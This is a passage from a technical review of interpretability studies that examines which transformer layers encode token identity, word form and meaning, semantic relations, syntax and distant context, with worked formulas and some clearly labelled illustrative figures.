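Busigin and Pinter's summary says that the process concentrates in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. That range fits words split into two pieces, but words split into four take 35 to 46 per cent of the layers in the models with learned positions and 57 per cent in BLOOM.

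They propose that a head with access to relative position can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out which token that is. They haven't tested this, for instance by training two otherwise identical models with different encodings. Evidence from GPT-2 is compatible with it. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated the first layer's attention scores from the weights alone. The position vectors favour nearby tokens in general, and some heads also favour tokens that are likely to form a word with the current one. For the piece "iens", one head ranks "sap" first (as in "sapiens") and "Al" second (as in "Aliens"). GPT-2's first layer therefore has what it needs to join pieces into words, but a general preference for nearby tokens is less precise than selecting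 the one directly before.

The method works only for words that also exist as single tokens. The tokenizer always splits rare words, technical terms and many names into several tokens, so they have no single-token version for comparison. Joining the tokens probably matters most for these words.

### What happens to token identity

Once the model has assembled a word, training favors discarding the word's identity. Voita and colleagues (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same architecture on the same data for translation, next-token prediction and filling in hidden tokens. At each layer they estimated the mutual information between a token and its hidden state, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

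In the next-token model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth while information about the next token rose. In the model that fills in hidden tokens, information about the current token fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost much less information about the current token.

The difference follows from what each model has to output. In a next-token model, once no later position can attend to the hidden state at "sofa", the word's identity is useful only for predicting the next word. A model that fills in blanks has to output the current token, so it rebuilds that token's identity.

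On this reasoning, token identity should decline all the way to the top in any model that generates text. Newer models show a less regular pattern. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, examined Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, along with two embedding models, which further training has adapted to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Their token-identity probe applies a linear map to the hidden state h,

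z = W h + b

and compares z by cosine similarity with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The probe is right if the current token scores highest.

Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. Cheng and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery with their word-detection probes.

A low score means that this probe recovers the token poorly, but the layer may still encode it. W has millions of entries, but the researchers typically limited its training set to 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens, or about 150,000 tokens. They also started training from the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. A probe trained this way probably favours layers with a format close to that of the input embeddings, so some of the dip may reflect a change of format.

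Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a similar return in the 36-layer Pythia-12B. They trained sparse autoencoders on individual layers and checked how often the resulting features were active in other layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 were common in the early layers, became rare in the middle ones and partly reappeared towards the output, most clearly in the final layer. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near the layers they came from.

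Sawmya and colleagues describe the returning features as lexical and semantic. But they recorded only the last token of each exam question and labelled the features by subject, such as physics or law, so the study can't show that the model recovered particular words. They also acknowledge that they describe the return without explaining it.

The returning features could also represent the next token instead of the current one. A hidden state near the output is turning into a prediction over the vocabulary, so it may regain a word-like format for that reason. The autoencoder features cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. The probe by Rizwan and colleagues can, because its correct answer is always the current token. Its performance recovered before the last layers and then got worse, at the point where one would expect the hidden state to represent mainly the next token.

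The probe's partial recovery still conflicts with the steady decline that Voita and colleagues found, but differences in either models or methods could explain the conflict. Voita and colleagues used smaller models and studied only the thousand most frequent tokens. They also grouped hidden states into clusters before measuring the information. Clustering captures broad differences but can miss a signal confined to a few directions, which a linear probe can still detect.

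### Sentences that share words

Two sentences can have similar representations at a layer where their individual words are hard to decode. To measure this, Rizwan and colleagues used sets of three sentences. The anchor might be "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", and its paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle". The distractor changes the anchor's meaning by replacing one word: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building".

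At each layer they turned a sentence into one vector, either by averaging the hidden states of its tokens or by taking the last token's hidden state. They scaled the vector to length 1 and measured the Euclidean distance D between sentences, for which

D² = 2 − 2 · cosine similarity

A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With a for the anchor, p for the paraphrase and d for the distractor, the success rate at layer ℓ over N triplets is

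SR(ℓ) = (number of triplets with D(a, p) < min{ D(a, d), D(p, d) }) / N

The distances below are invented to illustrate the calculation for the motorcycle sentences.

| Layer | D(a, p) | D(a, d) | D(p, d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.62 | Failure |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Success |

In the early layer, the two nearly identical sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the two that agree in meaning have 0.82. In the late layer, the two that agree in meaning have the higher similarity. If the three distances were in random order, D(a, p) would be the smallest a third of the time. A success rate below one third is therefore worse than chance, and means that shared words mislead the comparison.

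The test used 5,000 items from CounterFact, a set of factual prompts, and 4,752 items from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions that includes the motorcycle example. In CounterFact, the distractor is usually the same question about another person or place. In SugarCrepe++, it differs in an object, an attribute such as colour, or a relation such as "inside".

With averaged vectors, the success rate of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off in the upper ones. With the last token's vector, the rate stayed flat or rose slowly across those middle layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even there the models often failed on the captions. The instruction-tuned models closely followed the pretrained ones up to about the middle layers and improved faster after that, so instruction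 tuning seems to have changed mainly the later layers.

The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact. On the captions, they did best when the main object changed and still did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. Even training directly for similarity of meaning did not remove the effect of shared words.

Shared words can also affect a model's output. Rizwan and colleagues changed 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B by editing its weights, then tested prompts about unrelated facts. The top prediction changed for 57 per cent of the prompts worded like the edited fact, modestly more than the 49 per cent for prompts worded differently.

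To measure meaning more broadly, they tested every layer on tasks from MTEB, a public benchmark for text embeddings. Scores for classification, retrieval, matching pairs of texts and rating how similar two texts are generally rose in the early layers, dipped or stalled in the middle layers, and recovered near the final layer. Clustering scores mostly improved with depth, though unevenly, and reranking scores barely changed. The best layer was usually among the last few but often not the final one.

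Between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through the layers, token identity is hard to decode, scores on many of the meaning tasks are weak, and shared words distort sentence comparisons more than at other depths. Rizwan and colleagues call this region a valley and suggest that the model suppresses surface form there before it has fully organised the meaning.

### The dispute over the middle layers

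The valley occurs in the layers where prompt entropy is lowest and starts to rise again. Skean and colleagues had associated these compressed layers with the best embeddings, and Rizwan and colleagues present their own results as a correction to that finding.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Skean and colleagues mainly showed that some intermediate layer outperforms the last one, and a model whose best layer lies at 85 per cent of its depth would fit both that result and the other study. The studies do disagree about where the best layer lies, since Skean and colleagues often found it near the middle.

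The choice between averaging and using the last token doesn't seem to explain it. In the triplet tests, performance in the middle layers dipped under one method and stalled under the other, but these layers weren't the best under either.

Differences between models could explain some of the discrepancy. The Pythia models in which Skean and colleagues measured the compression valley were smaller than those in the newer study, which have about 3 to 12 billion parameters. But model family cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families also appear in the study by Odonnat and colleagues, who found that probes worked best at about 50 per cent of the depth, in the middle of the supposed valley.

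The choice of tasks has a clearer effect. Rizwan and colleagues found no valley for clustering or reranking, and Skean and colleagues included both clustering and ranking. Whether the valley appears in a benchmark average can therefore depend on the mix of tasks. The triplets are also unusually difficult, because their distractors are meant to expose reliance on shared words. A layer could separate sports news from finance news well and still confuse "inside" with "outside". However, studies on both sides of the dispute used classification tasks, and Odonnat and colleagues used only those.

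A difference in method could explain what remains. Odonnat and colleagues got their best results from token vectors that had been rescaled by a normalisation step, whereas Rizwan and colleagues averaged the raw hidden states and rescaled only the result. If one token's vector were far longer than the others in the middle layers, and much the same in every text, it would dominate the average and obscure differences between sentences. The same kind of outlier can lower prompt entropy, so the two valleys would then share a cause that has little to do with meaning. However, Rizwan and colleagues also found a valley in an embedding model whose entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, which is evidence against this being the complete explanation. Normalising each token's vector before averaging would be a simple test.

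It isn't safe to conclude that the middle layers are generally best or worst until someone runs both procedures on the same models and tasks. The later layers did better on the narrower problem of telling a change of meaning from a change of wording in all the models tested.

### Word form and word meaning

Sentence vectors mix many words together. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, looked at single words and asked whether a shared form or a shared meaning makes their activations more alike. They used 407 English nouns and verbs with more than one sense, such as "bank", and compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

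- same word, same sense ("bank" and "bank", both financial)
- same word, different sense (a financial "bank" and a river "bank")
- different word, same sense (a word and its synonym)
- different word, different sense

If M is the average similarity in a condition, the lexical contribution ratio is

R_lex = ( M(same word, different sense) − M(different word, same sense) ) / ( M(same word, same sense) − M(different word, different sense) )

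R_lex is positive when a shared form produces more similarity than a shared meaning, and negative when the reverse is true. It equals 1 if meaning makes no difference. For example, if the four averages, in the order of the list, are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, then R_lex is (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4.

The researchers computed it from activations inside the feed-forward blocks, so the values are a more direct measure of what each layer is processing than of what the residual stream holds. The table shows the values for Pythia-12B and LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers.

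| Layer | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 35 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 39 | – | 0.26 |

Most of the decline happens in the first ten layers. After that, the ratio moves up and down. In LLaMA-2-13B, it falls to 0.26 at layer 10, rises to 0.48 at layer 20 and then falls again. The rise comes at 38 to 50 per cent of the depth, which overlaps with the valley. The overlap may be a coincidence, because Pythia-12B has no comparable peak there. GPT-2's ratio drops from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In ELECTRA, which reads the text on both sides of a word, the ratio is lowest halfway through the layers and ends at 0.54.

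R_lex stayed above zero at every layer of the nine models, which range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In LLaMA-2-70B it averaged 0.45. A shared form therefore matters more than a shared meaning even near the output, although the advantage is considerably smaller there.

The influence of form is also concentrated in a small part of the activations. Ait Hou and Hwa removed the 20 directions that best separated words from their synonyms, at most 1 per cent of the dimensions, and R_lex fell by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 51 per cent in Pythia-1B. When they removed 50 directions, synonyms became more alike than two senses of the same word. A layer can therefore contain information about both form and meaning, and a similarity score may depend more on which takes up more of the vector than on which is present.

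None of these experiments directly measures fine-grained word similarity. A direct test would check at each layer whether "sofa" is closer to "couch" than to "chair", and closer to "chair" than to "lamp", then compare that order with people's judgements. Tests of synonyms and word senses are the nearest substitutes. On a word-sense task, Rizwan and colleagues found that probe accuracy on the two Gemma 3 models fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in the second half, but never exceeded its early-layer level there.

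Early layers show most clearly which word is present, and they seem at least as good as later layers for telling its senses apart. But similarity based on form persists through all layers, and the current token's identity becomes easier to read again after the middle layers. It is reasonable to say that early layers show fine-grained word similarity most clearly, but the evidence contradicts the stronger claim that it is found only there.

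## Meaning of items, relations and whole texts across layers

A model needs one word to represent "organ", but it has to combine two words to represent that an organ belongs in a church. The moral of a story may depend on nearly every sentence. Meaning is local when a word or a few neighbouring words carry it, and global when it depends on a whole passage. If the layers form a hierarchy, meaning that combines more text should be most readable in deeper layers.

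Testing this requires probing more than one kind of meaning. Bogdan used the same method for single objects, pairs of items and four-part analogies, so his results can be compared along the scale from local towards global.

### From one object to an analogy

Bogdan gave short texts to the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B and trained linear probes on every layer. The table shows where accuracy peaked.

| Meaning | Example text | What the probe predicts | Peak layers | Relative depth |
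|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | "An apple" | Whether the object has a property, such as being edible | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Object and scene | "In a desert, a bug" | How likely people think the object is to be there | 11 | 0.39 |
| Two objects | "A church and organ" | Whether people rate the two as related | About 11 | 0.39 |
| Food and animal | "A leaf and a deer" | Whether the animal would eat the food | 10 | 0.36 |
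| Analogy | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | Whether the analogy is valid | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |

Taken together, the three tests on pairs peaked in layers 8 to 12, a relative depth of 0.29 to 0.43. For single objects, accuracy fell after the early peak and rose again in the final layers, much as lexical information does.

A probe can score well on pairs without detecting any relation between the words if it learns which individual words tend to go with which label. Bogdan guarded against this when he divided the examples into folds, the groups that take turns as the test set. The scene test had 342 pairs, which people had rated on a four-point scale. He split them into six folds and kept all pairs with the same object in the same fold, so the probe could not succeed by learning that a particular object tends to get high ratings.

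The food-and-animal test is stricter. Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, then did the reverse. A leaf suits a deer but not a wolf, so a probe that had only learned "plants get eaten" would fail on the carnivores. He also normalised the activations with respect to the food to reduce the influence of the food alone. To beat chance, the probe needs a signal that the food and the animal match, and that signal must hold across different foods and animals.

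The other tests have weaker safeguards. The two-object test used only sixty word pairs, each in both orders, and the analogy test used fifty analogies, each in four equivalent orders. Bogdan doesn't state whether all versions of an item stayed in the same fold. If they were split across folds, the probe could have recognised items from its training set.

The analogy test also had two kinds of invalid example. In the easy kind, the second and fourth words change places ("Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree"), so the words within each pair no longer belong together. In the hard kind, the third and fourth words change places ("Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg"). Both pairs still make sense, so one can find the mistake only by comparing their order.

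When the probe read the hidden state at the second word, where only the first pair is available, accuracy peaked at about layer 10. At the fourth word, it peaked slightly later, at a similar depth for easy and hard examples. Rejecting the easy examples doesn't require comparing two relations, so the extra depth may come from reading a later word, with more text before it, rather than from that comparison. The increase in depth from single objects to pairs is larger and better supported than the increase from pairs to analogies.

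### How sharp the peaks are

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) tested word relations on a larger scale and found much flatter curves. It used 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a database of English words, for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (from "dog" to the more general "animal") and hyponyms (from "dog" to the more specific "beagle"). The probe also had to recognise 1,000 unrelated pairs, and no word appeared in both the training and the test set.

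In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms averaged 91 per cent across all layers and peaked at 98 per cent. On synonyms, the average was 72 per cent and the peak 74 per cent. The confidence intervals for the position of the peak were wide, and the relations did not peak in any consistent order. Diera and Scherp still conclude that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers, partly on the basis of a centre of mass,

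CoM = Σ ℓ · a(ℓ) / Σ a(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the accuracy at layer ℓ. Expressed as a relative depth, it was close to 0.5 for every relation and model. But a curve with the same accuracy at every layer has a centre of mass of exactly 0.5, so this number can't distinguish a signal concentrated in the middle from one spread evenly.

The two studies also probed different vectors. Bogdan probed the second item, where a relation can appear only after attention has brought in information from the first item. Diera and Scherp averaged the hidden states of all the tokens, so both words were in the vector from the start. A probe could pick up clues from the two words before the model had related them, which probably explains part of the flatness.

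It may also explain why accuracy fell when they reversed the word order and swapped the labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 88 to 81 per cent on hypernyms, but from 89 to 65 per cent on hyponyms. A probe that had fully captured the direction of the relation should have done as well on the reversed pairs as on the original ones.

Neither study tests whether the model uses the relation to produce its output. Lee, Song and colleagues tested this in *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) with prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which should continue with "George Orwell". They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and could not find the answer without the first pair. They prevented the final token from attending to one earlier word at a time, over a window of a fifth of the layers.

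In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, blocking "Persuasion" made little difference to accuracy, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" lowered it noticeably, mainly around the middle-to-upper layers. By that depth, the position of "Jane Austen" seems to hold the information the model uses from the first pair.

To find out what that position holds, Lee and colleagues inserted its hidden state into another prompt and had the model describe the state in words. When the model had solved the analogy, the description often included the relation ("author of") up to the middle-to-upper layers. When it had failed, the description left out the relation far more often but still included facts about the people and books.

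These results are compatible with the peaks in the small Llama. A relation may be encoded at the second word in a layer before the middle of the stack and reach the final token in later layers. The layer that appears to encode the relation would then depend on which token a researcher examines.

Forming the relation isn't always enough to solve an analogy. Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in failed analogies with one from a solved analogy, which corrected 32 to 38 per cent of them, depending on the model. In the analogies that still failed, they copied the hidden state of the second name to the word "as". This corrected another 26 to 38 per cent, although these figures are for the best combination of layers in each model.

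### Content behind a hundred words of filler

To study the later layers, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the target text. The filler was a vague reflection on thinking an issue through, almost identical in every example, and the probe read only its last word, "explore". Accuracy stayed well above chance but peaked at deeper layers than in the short texts. When the filler came before the target, it had almost no effect. The shift therefore appears when the model has to carry content to a later position, and isn't due to the length of the text.

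Some of the shift follows from the architecture. A text generator can attend only to earlier words, so it processes "a church and organ" the same way with or without the filler. If the relation becomes readable at "organ" after layer 11, attention can't bring it to "explore" before layer 12. The model could instead bring the two words over separately and relate them there, but that would also take more layers. The peak would therefore move deeper even if no layer specialised in long passages.

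### Two peaks in a larger model

Bogdan repeated several of the tests on the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its accuracy was similar to the small model's on the easier tests and higher on food and animals, hard analogies and buried content. Most surprisingly, its accuracy on pairs and analogies peaked twice across the layers, unlike the small model's.

| Content | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (80 layers) |
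|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8–12 (0.29–0.43) | 12–16 (0.15–0.20) and 25–33 (0.31–0.41) |
| Analogies | 10–15 (0.36–0.54) | 12–16 (0.15–0.20) and 25–33 (0.31–0.41) |
| Content behind filler | Deeper than in short texts | About 33–35 (0.41–0.44) |

The small model's only peak for pairs matches the large model's peak at layers 25 to 33 in relative depth, but is closer to its peak at layers 12 to 16 in absolute layer number. Both models may first compute the relation in roughly the same number of layers, and the larger one then processes it again later.

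The earlier content is easiest to decode at a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.44, before the middle of the model's layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model holds earlier text in its late layers, although 100 words is a short distance for a current model.

The two peaks are clearest in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The dip in these outputs at layers 17 to 24 means that those layers added less readable information about the relation, not that the residual stream lost any.

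Bogdan suggests two explanations for the dip and calls both speculative. The model may contain two hierarchies, one that builds meaning up to a phrase or sentence and another that uses the result to represent wider context. Or the model may draw on the wider context during the dip and then update its earlier, local representation. In support of a link with context, he found that the attention outputs become more informative about buried content in the layers where the dip occurs in short texts.

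However, the double peak comes from texts of only a few words, which have no wider context. The layers might perform the same operation even when there is no wider context to retrieve. A simpler possibility is that attention heads around layers 25 to 33 retrieve earlier content at any distance. They would carry information about "church" to "organ" in a short text and to "explore" in a long one, which would produce both the later peak in short texts and the peak for buried content. Blocking attention in those layers would test this, but Bogdan used only probes.

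He later found the same results, including the double peak, in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model. They did not appear in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its feed-forward weights for each token. DeepSeek-V2.5 has 236 billion parameters, so size alone is not enough to produce the pattern. The large Llama model is also instruction-tuned, because Meta released Llama 3.3 only in that form. Size may therefore not be the only relevant difference between the two Llama models.

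In the large model, the accuracy of probes on the attention outputs also zigzags from one layer to the next between about layer 40 and layer 70. Successive changes had an average autocorrelation of −0.33, so a rise tended to be followed by a fall, and changes further apart were almost uncorrelated. Bogdan takes the zigzag as a sign of coordination between adjacent layers. This is doubtful because random noise around a smooth curve would also produce a zigzag, with an autocorrelation of −0.5 between successive changes and zero between those further apart.

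In the small model, where the autocorrelation was −0.41, the zigzags in different tests were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.06), which suggests noise. In the large model they partly coincided (0.31), which independent noise wouldn't cause. Adjacent layers may do different parts of the processing, or some attention blocks may add less readable material whatever the text.

### Meaning compared with syntax

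Bogdan also probed for grammar but considered the results inconclusive. Differences between past, present and future tense were most readable in layers 3 to 5 of the small model. The difference between simple and perfect tenses became more readable up to layer 14 and then stayed level. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared syntax and meaning more systematically, mainly in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

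The study used about 2,000 English sentences, each paired with a syntax twin and a paraphrase. The syntax twin has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, while the paraphrase has the same meaning but a different structure. For "We must carefully observe the rules", a syntax twin is "We can barely see the stars" and the paraphrase is "The rules must be followed with care".

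To compare the original sentences with their partners at a given layer, Acevedo and colleagues looked at neighbours. Suppose that sentence 12 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 5 among the originals. They then ranked all the partners by their distance from partner 5 and noted the rank of partner 12. They did this for all N sentences, repeated it in the opposite direction, and calculated

similarity = 1 − ( sum of all ranks in both directions ) / N²

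With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 100 gives a similarity of 0.9. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and the similarity is 0.

Syntactic similarity varied little with depth. It stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers concatenated the vectors of a sentence's last tokens, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Averaging the vectors, which removes information about token order, weakened the syntactic signal and strengthened the semantic one.

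They then tried to isolate a sentence's meaning by translating it into six languages and averaging the hidden states of the translations, assuming that language-specific features would mostly cancel out. They subtracted the component along this average from each sentence's vector, the same operation as removing a probe's direction. This greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers, and had a larger effect than removing the average for an unrelated sentence. They removed syntax in the same way, using the average of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech.

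The table shows how removal affected the best result from any layer on two further tests. In one, a probe had to identify which of 96 part-of-speech sequences a sentence had. The other tested whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three candidates most similar to it.

| Model | Test | Nothing removed | Meaning removed | Syntax removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Syntax | 85% | 85% | 10% |
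| DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase | 85% | 66% | 90% |
| Qwen2-7B | Syntax | 82% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen2-7B | Paraphrase | 91% | 66% | 92% |
| Gemma3-12B | Syntax | 86% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma3-12B | Paraphrase | 55% | 42% | 64% |

Removing meaning did not change the syntax results, and removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find, probably because paraphrases differ in structure. The separation was less complete on the neighbour measure, where removing syntax noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Some overlap is expected, because a sentence's meaning depends partly on who does what to whom.

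Syntax remains readable from the first layer to the last, while meaning builds up towards the middle layers and then persists. These results don't fit a simple hierarchy in which syntax gives way to meaning. Removal affected meaning most in the middle layers, but this doesn't show that the model uses the representations there to write its output, because Acevedo and colleagues altered the vectors only after recording them, not while the model was generating text.

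The depth profile also depends on the model. In Gemma3-12B, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier than in the other two models and then dropped to its lowest point. Some of the models in which Rizwan and colleagues found a valley in the embedding benchmark were also Gemma 3 models, so the two results may reflect the same dip. A few extreme values are less likely to explain the drop here, because Acevedo and colleagues limited extreme activations and scaled each vector to the same length before comparing sentences. Their sentences had at most ten words, so the results do not cover meaning that builds up over a passage.

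### Stories and sermons

Lee and colleagues studied something closer to global meaning, using pairs of very short stories. For each source story, a model had to choose between a story with a parallel structure and one that mainly shared the source's nouns. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of pair. The probes' average accuracy reached 82.9 per cent in layers 20 to 30 of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.63.

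They also matched the stories token by token, counting two tokens as a match if each was the other's most similar token in the opposite story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose correctly, the parallel story had more matches than the distractor, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor had more matches in most layers.

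Longer texts have given less clear results. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs such as "Slow and steady wins the race". Probes on small Llama 3 models were scored on how well they ranked stories with the same proverb above the others, though the matching stories often shared few surface details. The score is 1 if every matching story ranks above all the others. Probes on individual layers scored between 0.33 and 0.35, with no clear peak, and using all the layers together gave 0.35.

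Prompting the small Llama models directly gave about the same score, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 0.82. The curve may be flat only because the small models barely represent a story's moral, and it doesn't show which layers represent the moral in models that do.

McGovern and colleagues also tested rhetorical parallels in Augustine's Latin sermons, where one phrase mirrors another. This time the probes' scores rose clearly with depth, from about 0.74 in the first three layers to a peak of 0.93 to 0.94 around layers 8 and 9, roughly halfway through the 16 layers of the smallest model. But a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, because parallel phrases usually stand close together. The probes may have detected position or local topic, with little contribution from rhetoric, so the rise may not show that global meaning forms in the middle layers.

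### Abstraction or retention

The same doubt applies to content from earlier in a text. If a probe at "explore" can detect that the church and the organ were related, the hidden state may contain traces of the two words or the relation between them. It may also contain a summary of the whole passage that happens to reflect the relation, and only this summary would be global meaning.

The food-and-animal texts help rule out separate traces of the food and the animal as the explanation. Plants go with herbivores and meat goes with carnivores, so a linear probe can't detect a match by adding one signal for the food to another for the animal. Bogdan also buried these texts and reports above-chance accuracy for the buried tests in general. The last word therefore probably carries information about the relation itself.

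This is still a fact about one short sentence. The filler never mentions the food or the animal, and the next word hardly depends on them, so Bogdan doubts that the result shows abstraction. Deeper layers may just compress content from a wider stretch of preceding text, whether or not it is relevant to what follows. On this view, a deep layer can hold local meaning from an earlier sentence.

A better test of abstraction is to change the items and keep the relations between them. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models could infer unstated relations even after the researchers replaced familiar names with new ones. Interventions on the hidden states also indicated that the models represent the structure of the relations separately from the identity of the items. Tests with buried texts could include the same change. If a probe trained on familiar words still worked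 when the sentence before the filler described the same relation between invented names, memory for particular words could not explain its success.

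## Distant context: which layers fetch it and which hold it

In Bogdan's tests with filler, the hidden state of one word carried traces of a sentence about 100 words earlier. The model may have passed that content along through the words in between, or an attention head may have read it directly from the earlier sentence. The common view that late layers carry distant context does not distinguish between these two explanations, and the studies behind it measured different things.

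### Reach, content and need

A layer's reach is how far back its attention heads attend. Its content is the information from distant text in its hidden states, including what earlier layers brought in. Need is whether removing distant text makes a prediction worse, and it depends on the text and the whole model.

A hidden state can carry distant content even if no head looks far back. Suppose that every head can see only the current token and the seven before it. After one layer, a hidden state can depend on 8 tokens. After three layers it can depend on 22, because each position draws on positions that have already drawn on earlier ones. With a window of w tokens, the hidden state after layer ℓ can depend on as many as

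ℓ · (w − 1) + 1

tokens. A head can also look far back and bring in almost nothing. Many heads send much of their attention to the very first token of a text, known as an attention sink, which tells the model little. An average attention distance can therefore be long in a layer that fetches no distant content.

Need has a simple measure called dependency length, which is the shortest preceding context that recovers 90 per cent of the model's full-context performance:

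dependency length = the smallest k for which performance(last k tokens) ≥ 0.9 · performance(full context)

Suppose a story names a boat's owner and, almost 3,000 tokens later, continues with "The boat belonged to". The invented figures below show how the probability a model gives the right name might depend on how much of the text it sees.

| Tokens of preceding text | Probability of the right name | Share of full-context performance |
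|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.57 | 95% |
| 8,000 (full context) | 0.60 | 100% |

The shortest length in the table that passes the 90 per cent mark is 3,000. For the word after "once upon a", three or four tokens would be enough.

Averages can hide long dependencies. Suppose a model gives the right token an average probability of 0.50, and one token in a hundred depends entirely on distant text. Without that text, the average falls only to 0.495, or 99 per cent of the original. A dependency length calculated from the average would be short, although some predictions would fail completely. Calculating the length for individual tokens is therefore safer.

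Dependency length is also unrelated to layer depth. The name of the boat's owner is equally necessary whether an attention head fetches it in layer 5 or layer 40.

### The view that higher layers reach further

Some of the early evidence for this view comes from machine translation. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Localness for Self-Attention Networks*, gave attention heads an adjustable window. For each word i, the model predicted a centre P and a window size D, then added a penalty to the attention score of every word j:

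G(i, j) = − (j − P)² / (2σ²), where σ = D / 2

With a window size of 10, a word ten places from the centre gets a penalty of −2, which multiplies its attention weight by about 0.14 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With a window size of 20, the penalty is −0.5 and the factor is about 0.61. The model learned the window sizes as it learned to translate, so they indicate how much context each layer came to use.

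In the six layers that read the source sentence, the windows tended to widen with depth, though the first layer also had wide ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first layer needs wide windows because the word embeddings it receives contain no context. They conclude that lower layers connect neighbouring words and higher layers connect words across phrase boundaries.

That is a modest distance, and the experiment did not test context from earlier paragraphs because its training sentences had at most 50 words. Adding windows to lower rather than higher layers also made little difference to translation quality. Windows in the bottom three layers raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 22.59 to 23.29, and windows in the top three raised it to 23.22.

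An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that many language models used before transformers, reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) adapted a method from brain research to measure how long that state depends on the content of earlier text. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". The network read the second part after either its real first part (intact context) or a passage from elsewhere in the novel (random context).

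The network receives the same words in the second part under both conditions, so any difference between its states must come from the earlier text. At the start of the second part, the states in the two conditions were almost uncorrelated. They then became more alike, though this happened more slowly in the higher of the network's two hidden layers. A second LSTM, which read single characters and had three layers, also retained context longest in its top layer.

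Units in the higher layer of the word-level network differed greatly in how long they held context. Chien and colleagues defined a unit's timescale as roughly the number of words it took for the difference between conditions to fall by half. About 70 per cent of the units had a timescale below three words, and only about 13 per cent had one above seven. Most units also showed little dependence on the earlier text if it ended with a full stop. The higher layer therefore holds context for longer on average mainly because of a small group of units, and it does so mostly within a sentence.

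In *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, Rae and Razavi (2020) varied how far back a transformer's layers could attend. They studied Transformer-XL, a language model that stores every layer's hidden states from earlier text so that later tokens can attend to them. The model performed comparably with a sixth as many of these long-range memories, and better when the researchers limited how far back the lower layers could attend.

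Lower layers therefore seem able to work without access to distant context. Even so, the top layers don't necessarily hold the most information from that context, since a middle layer could fetch it.

### Middle layers and longer contexts

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, compared the layers of language models with functional MRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second. They gave the same words to BERT, Transformer-XL and the LSTM-based ELMo, varying the length of the context. For each layer and context length, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to the brain recordings, then tested whether its predictions could identify which of two passages a person had been reading.

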